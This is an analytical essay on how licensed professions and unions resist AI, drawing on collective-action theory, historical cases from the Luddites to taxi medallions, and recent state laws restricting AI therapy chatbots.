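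Suppose a campaign to keep or abolish the licence costs $500,000. That is $5,000 per holder or $5 per customer, in each case a small fraction of what the person stands to gain. But one customer's $5 makes no difference to the outcome, and a customer who gives nothing still benefits if the others win. Most customers will therefore leave it to somebody else, if they have heard of the licence at all.

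The holders are also tempted to let others pay, but much less so because there are only 100 of them. Colleagues notice who hasn't contributed, and a missing $5,000 is noticeable in the budget. Five holders could pay for the whole campaign themselves and still come out ahead. Nearly 3,000 customers would have to give up their entire saving to raise the same amount.

In Olson's theory, larger groups can still organise if they offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as insurance, legal help or a journal, or if they can make people join. Professional bodies already do this, so lobbying costs them little extra, and doctors and lawyers who pay dues for other reasons also fund the campaign against AI.

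This divides the people AI affects in a way that has little to do with how much they lose. Freelance translators have lost a large part of their income, but they work alone, in many countries, for agencies that can replace them. Young people whom nobody hired have no association at all. Surgeons and court interpreters have lost far less and are much better placed to resist. (Neighbours who oppose a data centre are easier to organise than most consumers, because the nuisance falls on one place.)

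Automation can also weaken unions. *Unions and robots* argues that machines make skilled workers more productive, which gives them less reason to join unions that narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled pay. With fewer members, unions have less money and fewer volunteers to offer politicians in return for influence. In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Piero Stanig told PsyPost he suspected that the decline of unions may partly explain why anger about automation went to the right, and that the researchers were collecting data to test this. The idea would make sense if workers who once had a union to bargain over new machinery could now respond only by voting.

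### When power is at stake

Olson's theory does not explain why the holders in the licence example would fight abolition instead of accepting compensation. Customers would gain enough from abolition to compensate the holders in full and still be better off.

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that loss of income alone is a poor explanation for blocked technology. A group without political power can't block a technology, and a group with power would do better to let it in and use that power to take a share of the gains. Blocking makes sense when the technology would also destroy the group's power, because the group could then no longer enforce promises to share the gains.

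Ruling elites may fear that industry will create rivals or unrest. Frey and colleagues apply this idea to automation, arguing that workers who do not accept market outcomes may turn to political activism and threaten their leaders. A government may therefore restrict a machine to prevent unrest, even if the machine itself does the government no harm.

The argument also fits a licensed profession. Once the licence has gone, members have less reason to pay dues, regulators have less need of the profession's advice, and a later legislature can cancel the compensation. Licence holders who accept the deal would be giving up what lets them enforce it. The Utah medical board's dispute with the state over AI prescriptions was partly about the board's say in the decision. Doctors who sign a protest letter like the board's may be worried about patients, income and their say over medicine all at once,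 and outsiders cannot easily separate these concerns.

Unlike a threatened king, professions in a democracy can ask courts to enforce promises made to them. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, professionals should be more willing to accept compensation that is hard to take back, such as a lump sum or a lifelong exemption for current practitioners, than a yearly subsidy.

The success of resistance also depends on whose preferences count. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) models a vote on how much automation to allow. Wages are spread more evenly than wealth, so one vote per person permits less automation than the market would produce. If influence instead depends on money, the system may permit too much. Professionals do well either way, because they vote and can afford to donate.

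### Professionals are also the keenest users

Professionals use AI themselves, whereas factory workers had little use for industrial robots. In a 2026 Ipsos poll for the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative, about half of American workers with degrees used AI tools at least a few times a month, compared with about a quarter or fewer of those with only a high school education, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). Nearly half of the graduates expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with about a fifth of the high school group. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reports a similar split by income, with 40% of those earning $100,000 or more expecting improvement and 19% of those earning under $50,000.

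Some of that optimism may be premature. In the licence example, AI first raised the holders' pay and lowered it only later. Lawyers have no reason to oppose AI while it is raising their pay. By the time fees fall, the tools will be standard and clients will be used to the lower price, so the profession may start to resist only after resistance would have been most effective.

An American study suggests that AI's early gains have had political effects too. Antoniades and colleagues measured the number of job vacancies per unemployed person in each county, and how much of it came from AI jobs. Where the AI part was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic share of the presidential vote between 2020 and 2024 was 3.4 points higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 in Democratic strongholds. They found no such effect between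 2016 and 2020, before AI was in wide use. They attribute the effect to moderate voters rewarding the party in the White House for a good job market, and to the new jobs attracting graduates, who tend to vote Democratic.

The robot studies found the opposite, but the findings don't really conflict, because the AI study measures places that gained jobs and the robot studies measure places that lost them. Democrats also held the presidency at the time, and a Republican president might have received much of the same reward. An effect of 3.4 points is very large for a rise of about 0.1% in the share of AI vacancies. Although the researchers adjusted for other local changes, AI hiring may still reflect a county's general prosperity.

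Graduates who feel threatened look more like the factory workers. In Knotz's survey, graduates who expected a machine to replace them were about 3 percentage points more likely to support the populist right than other graduates. They were also about 2 points less likely to support the left, though that difference could be due to chance. Knotz found no significant effect among people without degrees. Anxious graduates wanted more direct help, such as unemployment benefits and a tax on robots, and less spending on training. That preference moved some of them towards the left, so something else must explain their greater support for the populist right. Knotz suspects an authoritarian reaction to threat, which the survey didn't measure.

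A survey taken at one moment can't show that people feared losing their jobs before they came to like populist parties, because distrust of the system may lead to both. Still, a 3-point shift among people who vote and donate more than most would matter to the parties that rely on them.

### What people want done about AI, and what they do

Experiments can show whether AI itself changes political views, but their results so far differ. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, had some of 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom use generative AI. Those who used it felt no greater risk to their jobs and liked the technology better, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers who watched videos of a language model doing their occupation's main task changed their views on restrictive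 policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not on redistribution.

The difference may come from what people saw. People who try a chatbot learn that it is useful, and perhaps that it will make some people rich, but those who watch it do their own job see it as competition. Professionals are likely to have both experiences, which makes their politics hard to predict.

The largest experiment tested whether political messages about AI would get people to act. In October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who read no message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and about 45% said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions (one for AI, one against it and one balanced). Across the whole sample, only about 3% signed.

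The other participants first read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement that warned of lost jobs and promised protection raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 points but did not increase willingness to sign. An optimistic statement cut willingness to sign by 3 points, and a balanced one cut it by 3.5. When the researchers asked about policy again about two months later, the effects on opinion had disappeared. They conclude that politicians have little to gain from raising the subject, which would explain why so few had.

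The 3% probably understates what people would do. The polling company allowed the link to the petition only at the end of the survey, when many people just want to finish. A single text by a fictitious politician is also a weak substitute for a real campaign, and the survey was done two years ago, before the shortfall in junior hiring became so visible. Even at 3%, a petition signed by that share of all Americans would be enormous.

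On average, messages about AI moved people towards the balanced petition, but they increased disagreement among people whose own work was highly exposed to AI. The experiment doesn't show which professions those people belonged to, though many exposed jobs are in offices.

Petitions are a poor test of how a profession resists. Licensed professionals usually have a board that the state must at least listen to, an association with lawyers, and an existing law that they only have to defend. They can skip the stage at which most of the public drops out, as the Utah medical board did with a letter from eleven members.

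## How incumbents resisted earlier technologies, and what they won

English textile workers in 1811 had no licensing board to protest on their behalf, and the law banned most joint action over wages, so they broke machines. They were called Luddites, a word that now means people who resist technology pointlessly. Other incumbents have done much better. American dairy farmers got Congress to tax margarine for 64 years, and dockers on the Pacific coast accepted new machinery in return for about $29 million.

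### The Luddites

The Luddites were mostly skilled workers who objected to how employers used machines (Binfield 2004, *Writings of the Luddites*). In Nottinghamshire, employers made cheap stockings by cutting and sewing cloth from wide knitting frames, and hired people who hadn't finished the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In Yorkshire, the new shearing frame threatened the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with shears weighing up to fifty pounds. The frame did the job worse but needed less skill.

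Much of the wrecking was a way of bargaining, which Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages, often on frames they rented from the employer, so an ordinary strike was hard to enforce. Strike-breakers couldn't use a broken frame, so the Nottinghamshire Luddites broke old frames as well as new ones.

The law had once protected the croppers. In the sixteenth century, Parliament banned the gig mill, a machine that prepared cloth for shearing. But in June 1809 it repealed several of the old Acts on the woollen trade, according to *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Yorkshire attacks began two and a half years later.

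Parliament's Frame Breaking Act of March 1812 made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking frame. Anyone who had somebody else's frame at home also had to tell the owner of any damage within 24 hours and testify before a magistrate. Parliament evidently expected people to keep quiet, and Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite. A later Frame Breaking Act replaced the death penalty with transportation for at least seven years. The government also sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to fight in Portugal and Spain in 1808.

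Hobsbawm argues that innovating employers won because the state backed them, even though most of public opinion, including many small manufacturers, was against them. Earlier, after weavers rioted in the west of England in 1726–27, Parliament had approved an agreement that gave the weavers much of what they wanted, but by 1812 manufacturers had far more influence in London.

Repression only partly explains why the Luddites stopped. Binfield also credits the reopening of foreign markets, cheaper food and some concessions on wages and the use of machines. Wrecking could also delay the adoption of machines, as riots by shearmen did in Wiltshire in 1802. Petitioners complained in 1816 that Trowbridge, which had no machines during the war, was getting more every day.

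### The Swing riots

The largest wave of machine-breaking came in 1830, when farm labourers in southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines in the name of the fictional Captain Swing. Threshing, or separating grain from its husk, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income when done by hand. A horse-driven machine multiplied each worker's output by about five.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and compared the results with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

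That comparison could mislead in either direction, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided the machines, and some places with machines may also have had other grievances. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred light soils for wheat. Parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, but they had been no calmer than other parishes before 1830 and had similar population density and spending on poor relief. Each extra machine that a parish had because of its soil led to about 6.5 more riots.

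This estimate is almost certainly too high for a single machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had advertised one. If the advertisements missed machines at the same rate everywhere, there were about nine machines for each one advertised, and the effect of one machine is closer to 0.7 riots. That is still large, given that the average parish had 0.3 riots.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to graze animals. These comparisons don't use the soil test, so they are only suggestive. Voth told the American Economic Association that the question is why the countryside was ready to riot. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium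 were part of the reason.

After the Swing riots of 1830, in which English farm workers broke threshing machines, courts passed 252 death sentences. Nineteen people were executed and 481 were transported to Australia, as Randall (2009) reports in *Captain Swing*. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose 1969 book Randall reviews, concluded that no other protest movement of the time was punished as harshly. They also concluded that the threshing machines "did not return on the old scale", which would make Swing the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century.

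The labourers may not deserve all the credit, because many farmers disliked the machines too. Around Hindon in Wiltshire, some farmers left them out for the rioters to break. After some magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, reminded magistrates that machines were "as much entitled to the protection of the Law" as other property. A working-paper version of the soil study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that riot areas adopted and patented less new technology for decades afterwards. The published article doesn't repeat this finding, so it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed.

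### Taxing margarine

American dairy farmers, unlike the labourers, had votes. Margarine, a cheap substitute for butter, reached the United States in the 1870s. In 1886 Congress taxed it at two cents a pound and charged makers and sellers annual fees. Some states went further. Pennsylvania banned margarine, and New Hampshire required sellers to dye it pink until the Supreme Court struck down that rule in 1898.

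Dairy farmers had a reasonable argument, since some shopkeepers passed margarine off as butter. Clear labels would have solved this problem. In 1902 Congress instead raised the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent, which protected butter from the version customers wanted. Manufacturers responded by selling white margarine with a packet of dye to knead in at home.

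The coalition behind the margarine tax eventually split. Manufacturers had turned to American cottonseed and soybean oil, so many farmers now earned money from margarine. Butter shortages during the Second World War also won many consumers over to margarine. Congress repealed the tax in 1950, but Wisconsin, the best-known dairy state, kept its ban on yellow margarine until 1967. By then Americans were eating more margarine than butter. Dairy farmers had failed to stop margarine, but they had delayed it by two generations, which was worth a great deal to those farming at the time.

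### Paying musicians and dockers

In the late 1920s, films with recorded sound put thousands of American cinema musicians out of work. Records then threatened live players on radio and in dance halls, but musicians made those records, which gave their union, the American Federation of Musicians, leverage. On 1 August 1942 its president, James Petrillo, ordered members to stop recording for commercial companies. They could still perform live and make records for the armed forces.

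The record companies released stockpiled recordings for a while and hired singers, who were outside the union, to perform without a band. The government's wartime labour board ordered the musicians back to work, and President Roosevelt appealed to Petrillo in person, without success. But Decca depended on records and couldn't wait as long as its larger rivals. It settled in September 1943 and could then release new music while they couldn't. Columbia and RCA Victor gave in in November 1944.

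The record companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free concerts. The deal didn't limit how much anyone could record, and musicians displaced by records got occasional paid work but didn't get their old jobs back. In 1947 Congress outlawed funds controlled solely by a union, and the musicians needed a second recording ban in 1948 to win a replacement fund with an independent trustee.

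The dockers' agreement was more generous. The ILWU, their union on the Pacific coast, had long enforced rules on gang sizes and how much cargo a sling could carry. In October 1960 it agreed to let employers change working methods freely. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year for five and a half years. Fully registered dockers got a promise of no layoffs, a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their hours, and money to retire early.

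The union could win such a deal because it shared control of hiring at every major port on the coast, so shipping companies couldn't avoid it by docking elsewhere. Cargo traffic grew during the Vietnam War, so the income guarantee was hardly needed. Casual dockers and the young men who would have become dockers later had no such guarantees. The peace wasn't permanent, and the union struck for more than four months in 1971–72, partly over who would load containers.

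### Overrunning the taxi medallion

A taxi medallion is a permit to pick up passengers on the street. New York has limited the number of medallions since 1937, so the price was almost entirely an advance payment for the extra income that scarcity would bring. In 2014 a medallion could sell for more than $1 million, and many drivers had borrowed heavily to buy theirs. By 2018 the price had fallen below $200,000. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber caused only part of the fall, because reckless lending had earlier pushed the price above what fares could support.

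Only medallion cabs could pick up passengers on the street, but cars booked in advance came under other rules, which didn't cap their number. Smartphones made booking almost as quick as hailing a cab, and Uber grew under those rules. In 2015 the mayor proposed a limit on ride-hailing cars, and Uber rallied its customers and drivers against it. The city didn't impose one until 2018, after most of the damage to medallion owners had been done. The owners were in a weak position partly because the change was so fast. Within four years, their opponents included many voters who liked the new service.

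A federal appeals court ruled in a 2016 Chicago case that owning a taxi permit doesn't include a right to be free from competition. Governments could still choose to compensate the owners. The Australian state of Victoria paid A$100,000 for a holder's first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more, and introduced a levy on trips. New York acted later and did less, reducing medallion owners' debts through a 2021 scheme.

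### A sedation machine and do-it-yourself law

Sedasys is often cited as an example of doctors defeating a machine. The device, made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, gave patients the sedative propofol during routine examinations such as colonoscopies, which an anaesthetist would otherwise do. In 2009 an expert panel advised the FDA to approve it, provided that a team of three was present, according to Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected that the machine lacked enough safety data and couldn't prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The society supported the FDA's decision to refuse approval in 2010, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

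The FDA also used anaesthetists' work as the standard of comparison. Becker's ASC's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* describes how the agency asked for data from a control group that included anaesthetists, and the company protested that the agency had never raised this before. Meanwhile, regulators in Canada and Europe approved the machine, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *J&J's Ethicon Endo-Surgery Receives Canadian, European Approval for Computer-Assisted Sedation System*. In May 2013 the FDA relented and allowed the machine to be used for minimal to moderate sedation of adults who were healthy or only mildly ill (FDA, 2013).

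Three years later the company withdrew Sedasys. Only a handful of facilities were using it, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on other devices, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions "tremendous pushback" from anaesthetists and a wider company restructuring.

Anaesthetists' opposition probably explains only part of Sedasys's failure. Their objections probably contributed to a delay of nearly four years and may have discouraged buyers, but hospitals were free to buy the machine from 2013, and few did. It suited only some patients, sedated them lightly, and saved less if a team of three had to stay in the room. The safety concerns may also have been sound. Nobody has shown how well Sedasys would have sold if anaesthetists had welcomed it.

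Lawyers were less successful against do-it-yourself law. In 1965 Norman Dacey, who wasn't a lawyer, published *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestseller full of forms for passing on property without going through the courts. A New York lawyers' association sued Dacey for practising law without a licence and won at first. In 1967 the state's highest court reversed the decision, because a book offers general advice and creates no relationship of trust with a particular reader.

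In 1999 a federal judge barred the program Quicken Family Lawyer from sale in Texas. Within months the state legislature changed the law to allow such programs if they carried a clear warning that they were no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban. LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal documents from customers' answers, fought the North Carolina State Bar for years after the bar told it to stop in 2008. In a 2015 settlement, LegalZoom agreed to have local lawyers review its templates and to warn customers that these didn't replace a lawyer's advice.

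A Supreme Court ruling had strengthened LegalZoom's position that year. The court held that North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, could face antitrust suits for ordering teeth-whitening businesses to close, because the state wasn't actively supervising the board. A board run by the profession it regulates therefore takes a legal risk when it acts alone against a new competitor, and it is safer getting the legislature to act.

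### How American licensing spread

Professionals can fight in these ways because an earlier generation won licensing laws. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) uses the texts of state and federal laws to record when governments began regulating more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. The share of workers in licensed occupations rose from about 6% in 1950 to more than 20% in 2020.

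The analysis starts from a model in which a politician cares about contributions from organised groups and the welfare of everybody. If the politician gives general welfare a weight of *ψ* relative to contributions, the welfare of organised groups has a total weight of 1 + *ψ*, and everybody else's has a weight of *ψ*. In the earlier licensing example, where holders gained $5,500 an hour and buyers lost $8,525, this politician would support the licence as long as *ψ* was below about 1.8.

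To see how far public welfare explains licensing, Carollo and colleagues scored occupations on how much harm a mistake can do, how complex the work is and how much contact with other people it involves. An occupation one standard deviation higher on any of these scores was 7–9 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020. Together, the scores explain nearly half of the differences between occupations in how many workers hold a licence. However, every state licenses barbers and cosmetologists, whose work is neither very risky nor very complex.

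These scores predict which occupations get licences, but they don't prove that lawmakers were protecting the public. In the model, customers pay more when they value the training that a licence guarantees, so an association gains too. Even a politician who cared only about contributions would therefore license surgeons before florists.

The evidence that professions influenced licensing comes mainly from timing. Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including doctors, nurses, accountants and estate agents. Within five years of an association's founding, the occupation was about 20 percentage points more likely to be regulated by the state than in states without an association. This likelihood was not rising just before the founding. The founding of civil engineers' state associations made no difference, which is consistent with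 professional influence because their main national society at first opposed licensing.

The 20 points probably measure the effect of a whole campaign, not just of having an organisation, because people often founded associations to get a law. Maryland's nurses wrote in 1906 that state registration had been the main early work of all the nursing associations. Founders may also have chosen moments when a law looked within reach, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

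New competitors also prompted regulation. Between 1870 and 1940, states regulated an occupation sooner where more European immigrants were likely to enter it. The estimate of likely entry is based on where earlier migrants from each country had settled and what jobs they held in other states. Some laws targeted newcomers openly, such as Wisconsin's 1913 accountancy law, which required citizenship. Immigration is the closest parallel to AI in the historical data, since both add suppliers. However, citizenship rules don't apply to software, so keeping it out requires a law about the task itself.

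States permanently repealed fewer than 5% of these licensing rules, often after the occupation had practically vanished, as with watchmakers and horseshoers. More than half of the milder rules, such as registers that anyone could join, later became full licences. A possibly invented story from 1952 illustrates the mixed motives behind licensing. A governor asked tradesmen who wanted a licence whether they were protecting the public or creating a monopoly, and their spokesman replied, "we're interested in a little of each."

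### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Did the state want the technology? | Incumbents' hold on the work | Could rivals elsewhere use it? | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Yes | Old trade laws, partly repealed | Yes | Some wage concessions | Crushed, with some delay |
| Swing rioters | It protected the owners | None | Yes | None that lasted | Crushed, but machines returned slowly |
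| Dairy farmers | No strong need | Votes in Congress | Yes, in other states | None | Taxed the rival for 64 years |
| Musicians | No strong need | Union control of players | Yes, once Decca settled | Royalty fund | Paid off |
| Dockers | Yes | Joint control of hiring | Hard to avoid the ports | About $29 million | Paid off |
| Taxi owners | Divided | Permit for street pick-ups only | Yes, through pre-booked cars | Little, and late | Overrun |
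| Anaesthetists | Cautious | Role in hospitals and safety rules | Yes, but patients rarely travel | None | Delayed; the machine then sold poorly |
| Lawyers | Some legislatures helped it | Licence to advise clients | Yes, by post and online | None | Won only warnings and reviews |

The cases fit the idea that what incumbents win depends on how long they can delay a technology. Suppose a machine would save employers $20 million a year and cost the workers $25 million in total. If the workers can delay it for three years, the employers would lose $60 million, so any payment between $25 million and $60 million leaves both sides better off. If the workers can delay it for only a month, the employers would lose less than $2 million and will offer little. The dockers could threaten a long delay. The Luddites could too in places, but they had no organisation that could promise an employer the attacks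 would stop after a deal.

The state's support for a technology mattered less than one might expect. Governments wanted both textile machinery and efficient ports, yet they sent soldiers against the frame-breakers and accepted a settlement with the dockers. Breaking frames was a crime, while the law recognized the dockers' union as a legitimate bargaining partner, a status unions had lacked a century earlier.

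Legal protection worked when it covered every route to the customer. Taxi owners had strong licences, but these did not cover every kind of ride, and lawyers' control over personal advice did not extend to books. Competition from other places also depends on the kind of work. A Texan could buy a legal form from California, but few Americans would fly to Canada for a cheaper colonoscopy.

Eight cases are too few to establish a firm rule. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in sixteen ways, so the cases cover at most half of the combinations and can't show which factor mattered most.

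### What the record leaves out

Successful resistance may leave no record. If a company hears that a hospital's doctors will refuse a device, it may never build it, which leaves historians no launch to write about. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, makes a similar point about threats and grumbling against machines, and calls the recorded cases "the tip of a larger anti-machine iceberg". In one Surrey parish in 1791, labourers only threatened a farmer's new threshing machine, and we know about it because a farming journal happened to report it.

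Historians at first undercounted even open violence. In 1969, Hobsbawm and Rudé listed 1,475 incidents in the Swing riots. Local historians who later searched county by county found 3,283, including four times as many arson attacks as the 1969 list.

Historians can underestimate how often resistance works if they miss incumbents' quiet victories. Suppose incumbents resist 40 technologies, quietly stop 20, delay 8 and lose to 12. If historians know about every public fight but only two of the quiet victories, they count 12 defeats in 22 cases. Resistance then seems to fail 55% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. The opposite error is to credit incumbents with killing a product that customers didn't want. Sedasys may be partly such a case.

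### What carries over to AI

AI that people use directly is more like the legal websites than like Sedasys, because it reaches customers without a hospital or law firm having to buy it. A profession therefore can't stop it simply by refusing to cooperate. But the lawyers' defeats don't settle the present suits against AI companies. Dacey won because his book gave every reader the same advice, whereas a chatbot answers one person about their own case. Incumbents have more power where AI needs a professional's signature or a hospital's approval. They may not need a ban there, because costly conditions on staffing or evidence can make the tool not worth buying.

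Compensation seems most likely where one organisation can delay a valuable change and then guarantee an end to disputes. Freelance translators can do neither, so these cases give them little reason to expect a deal like the dockers'. The musicians and dockers also won the most for people already in the trade. A similar bargain over AI could protect existing staff while keeping out juniors, who already seem to bear much of the loss.

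Timing may matter as much as organisation. Hobsbawm noticed that employers usually brought in machines during good years, when displaced workers could find other jobs. By the time trade declined, new workers were running the machines and the best moment to object had passed. Professionals whose incomes AI is now raising could also wait too long to object. But if AI affects many kinds of office work at once, fewer displaced workers will find other jobs, and evidence from the Swing riots suggests that their resistance would be stronger.

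Licensing laws have spread slowly, which is a reason to doubt that new ones will protect many incumbents from AI. Among occupations that at least half the states eventually regulated, a new rule took about 35 years to reach 25 states in the early twentieth century, and about half as long after 1950. Neighbouring states tend to copy one another, so a popular restriction on AI could spread faster. But even if it took only five years, AI would by then be very different from the kind its drafters had in mind.

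## Laws and contracts that professions and unions have sought against AI

Restrictions on AI therapy are spreading much faster than licensing laws used to. Nevada and Illinois passed laws in 2025, and at least six more states followed in the first half of 2026. Other groups have had mixed results. American film writers and actors won limits on AI by going on strike. A New York bill covering more than a dozen professions, from doctors to architects, stalled before either chamber voted on it. California's governor twice vetoed bills that would have required a person in driverless trucks. Translators have won very little.

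### Five kinds of demand

These groups have asked for five kinds of rule, which differ in how much work they leave open to AI.

| Demand | Example | What AI may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a title | Tennessee bars AI systems from posing as mental health professionals | Give the same advice under an honest label |
| Reserve a task | Illinois lets only licensed people provide therapy | Paperwork |
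| Require a human in the loop | A trained person in every driverless heavy truck | Most of the work, while somebody watches |
| Create liability | New York users could sue over a chatbot's professional advice | Whatever the company is willing to pay damages for |
| Require consent and pay | Studios need an actor's agreement to use a digital copy | Whatever the person agrees to |

A law that lets only licensed people perform a task protects a profession's income far more than a law that only restricts who can use the professional title. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would pay for a therapist if AI didn't exist. Once therapy chatbots arrive, 600 still want a person, 300 are happy with a chatbot that is labeled as one, and 100 use a chatbot only because it is presented as a licensed psychologist. A title rule sends the 100 back to therapists, while a task rule sends back up to 400. Most of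 the argument about AI therapy laws concerns the other 300. Only the task rule protects them if they are wrong to trust the chatbot, but it makes them pay more for no benefit if they are right.

The number of jobs protected by requiring human oversight depends on how many machines one person may supervise. Requiring a driver in every truck keeps one job per truck, while requiring a doctor to be responsible for an AI's prescriptions, as in Utah, keeps far fewer jobs because one doctor can oversee many of them.

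Liability works like a price on each answer. Suppose a chatbot answers a million legal questions, and one answer in 10,000 costs the user $20,000. If the company has to pay for that harm, it owes $2 million, or $2 a question. The company will keep answering questions if each answer is worth more than $2 to it, and the price falls as the chatbot improves.

### The AI therapy laws

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars AI companies from stating or implying that their systems are therapists or can provide professional mental health care. Companies also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as such care if a person provided it. That wording seems to leave out ChatGPT and other general chatbots, whatever people discuss with them. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. Licensed clinicians may not use AI directly with patients,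 but they may use it for scheduling, billing and session notes if they check the results.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

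Illinois also limits what licensed therapists may do with AI. They may not let it "detect emotions or mental states" or engage in any "therapeutic communication" with clients, including reassurance. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The law's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, probably because the drafters wanted to spare psychiatrists the limits on AI. But on a literal reading, the law would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy.

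The 2026 laws range from simple title rules to bans like the one in Illinois. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists five of the six states in the table below, and *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (MultiState) includes the sixth, Idaho.

| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | AI may not claim to be a qualified mental health professional |
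| Idaho | Enacted spring 2026 | Same as Tennessee |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | AI may not deliver mental health services independently |
| Maine | 29 July 2026 | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | Bans therapy chatbots and limits clinicians' use of AI |
| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy, and AI may not make their decisions |

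California had already restricted AI's use of professional titles across health care. A 2025 law bars AI systems from using words or letters that imply a health care licence, and the licensing boards enforce it, according to *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements* (Helms, 2025), written for the state's behavioural health board.

### Who drafted and opposed them

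Social workers led the campaigns for the first two laws. *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan’s Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support*, published by the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW), describes that state's bill as "an initiative" of the chapter. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from NASW's Nevada chapter, calls that state's law "A Profession-Led Victory" and credits members who helped draft the bill, testified and paid the dues that funded the lobbying. Kyle Hillman spoke for the association in both states.

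Mancur Olson's theory of small groups would predict this. The Illinois chapter has more than 5,000 active members, and it already had staff, a newsletter and contacts in the legislature. A national association can also promote a successful bill in other states. According to Helms, a Pennsylvania bill defined the permitted uses of AI in essentially the same way as the Illinois law.

The Illinois bill passed both chambers unanimously. The American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois and the Illinois Medical Society supported it, according to NASW-IL (2025). The state department that licenses therapists also advised on the bill, as Hillman acknowledged in its press release (IDFPR, 2025).

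There was little organised opposition in Nevada. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* criticises the hearings as one-sided and says technology trade associations stayed away. But the industry did take part behind the scenes. In the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Education* (2025), the social workers' lobbyist says their association accepted changes to two definitions that TechNet, a technology trade group, had requested. One change exempted companies that merely "own" an AI system from the law.

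TechNet's modest requests make sense because the Nevada law threatened little of what its larger members sell. The companies with the most to lose were makers of therapy apps, such as Earkick, which the lobbyist named at the hearing, and they had no comparable representation there.

### New York's S7263

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced New York's bill S7263 in April 2025. The first version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if it came from a person. It covered law, medicine, nursing, dentistry, pharmacy, psychology, social work, engineering, architecture and several other fields, but not accountancy. People could sue the company behind the chatbot for the damage they suffered, and for legal fees if the company had broken the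 law wilfully. The company could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

The effect of this wording depended on the courts. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a law firm's briefing, points out that it was unclear what counted as a "substantive" answer or as "practice" of a profession, or which company in a chain of suppliers would be responsible. It predicts that companies would have blocked or abandoned legal and health questions to be safe. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* finds a more basic problem in the bill's use of the existing ban on unlicensed legal practice, which applies to "any natural person". The bill borrowed that ban without defining when a chatbot's answer counts as legal practice.

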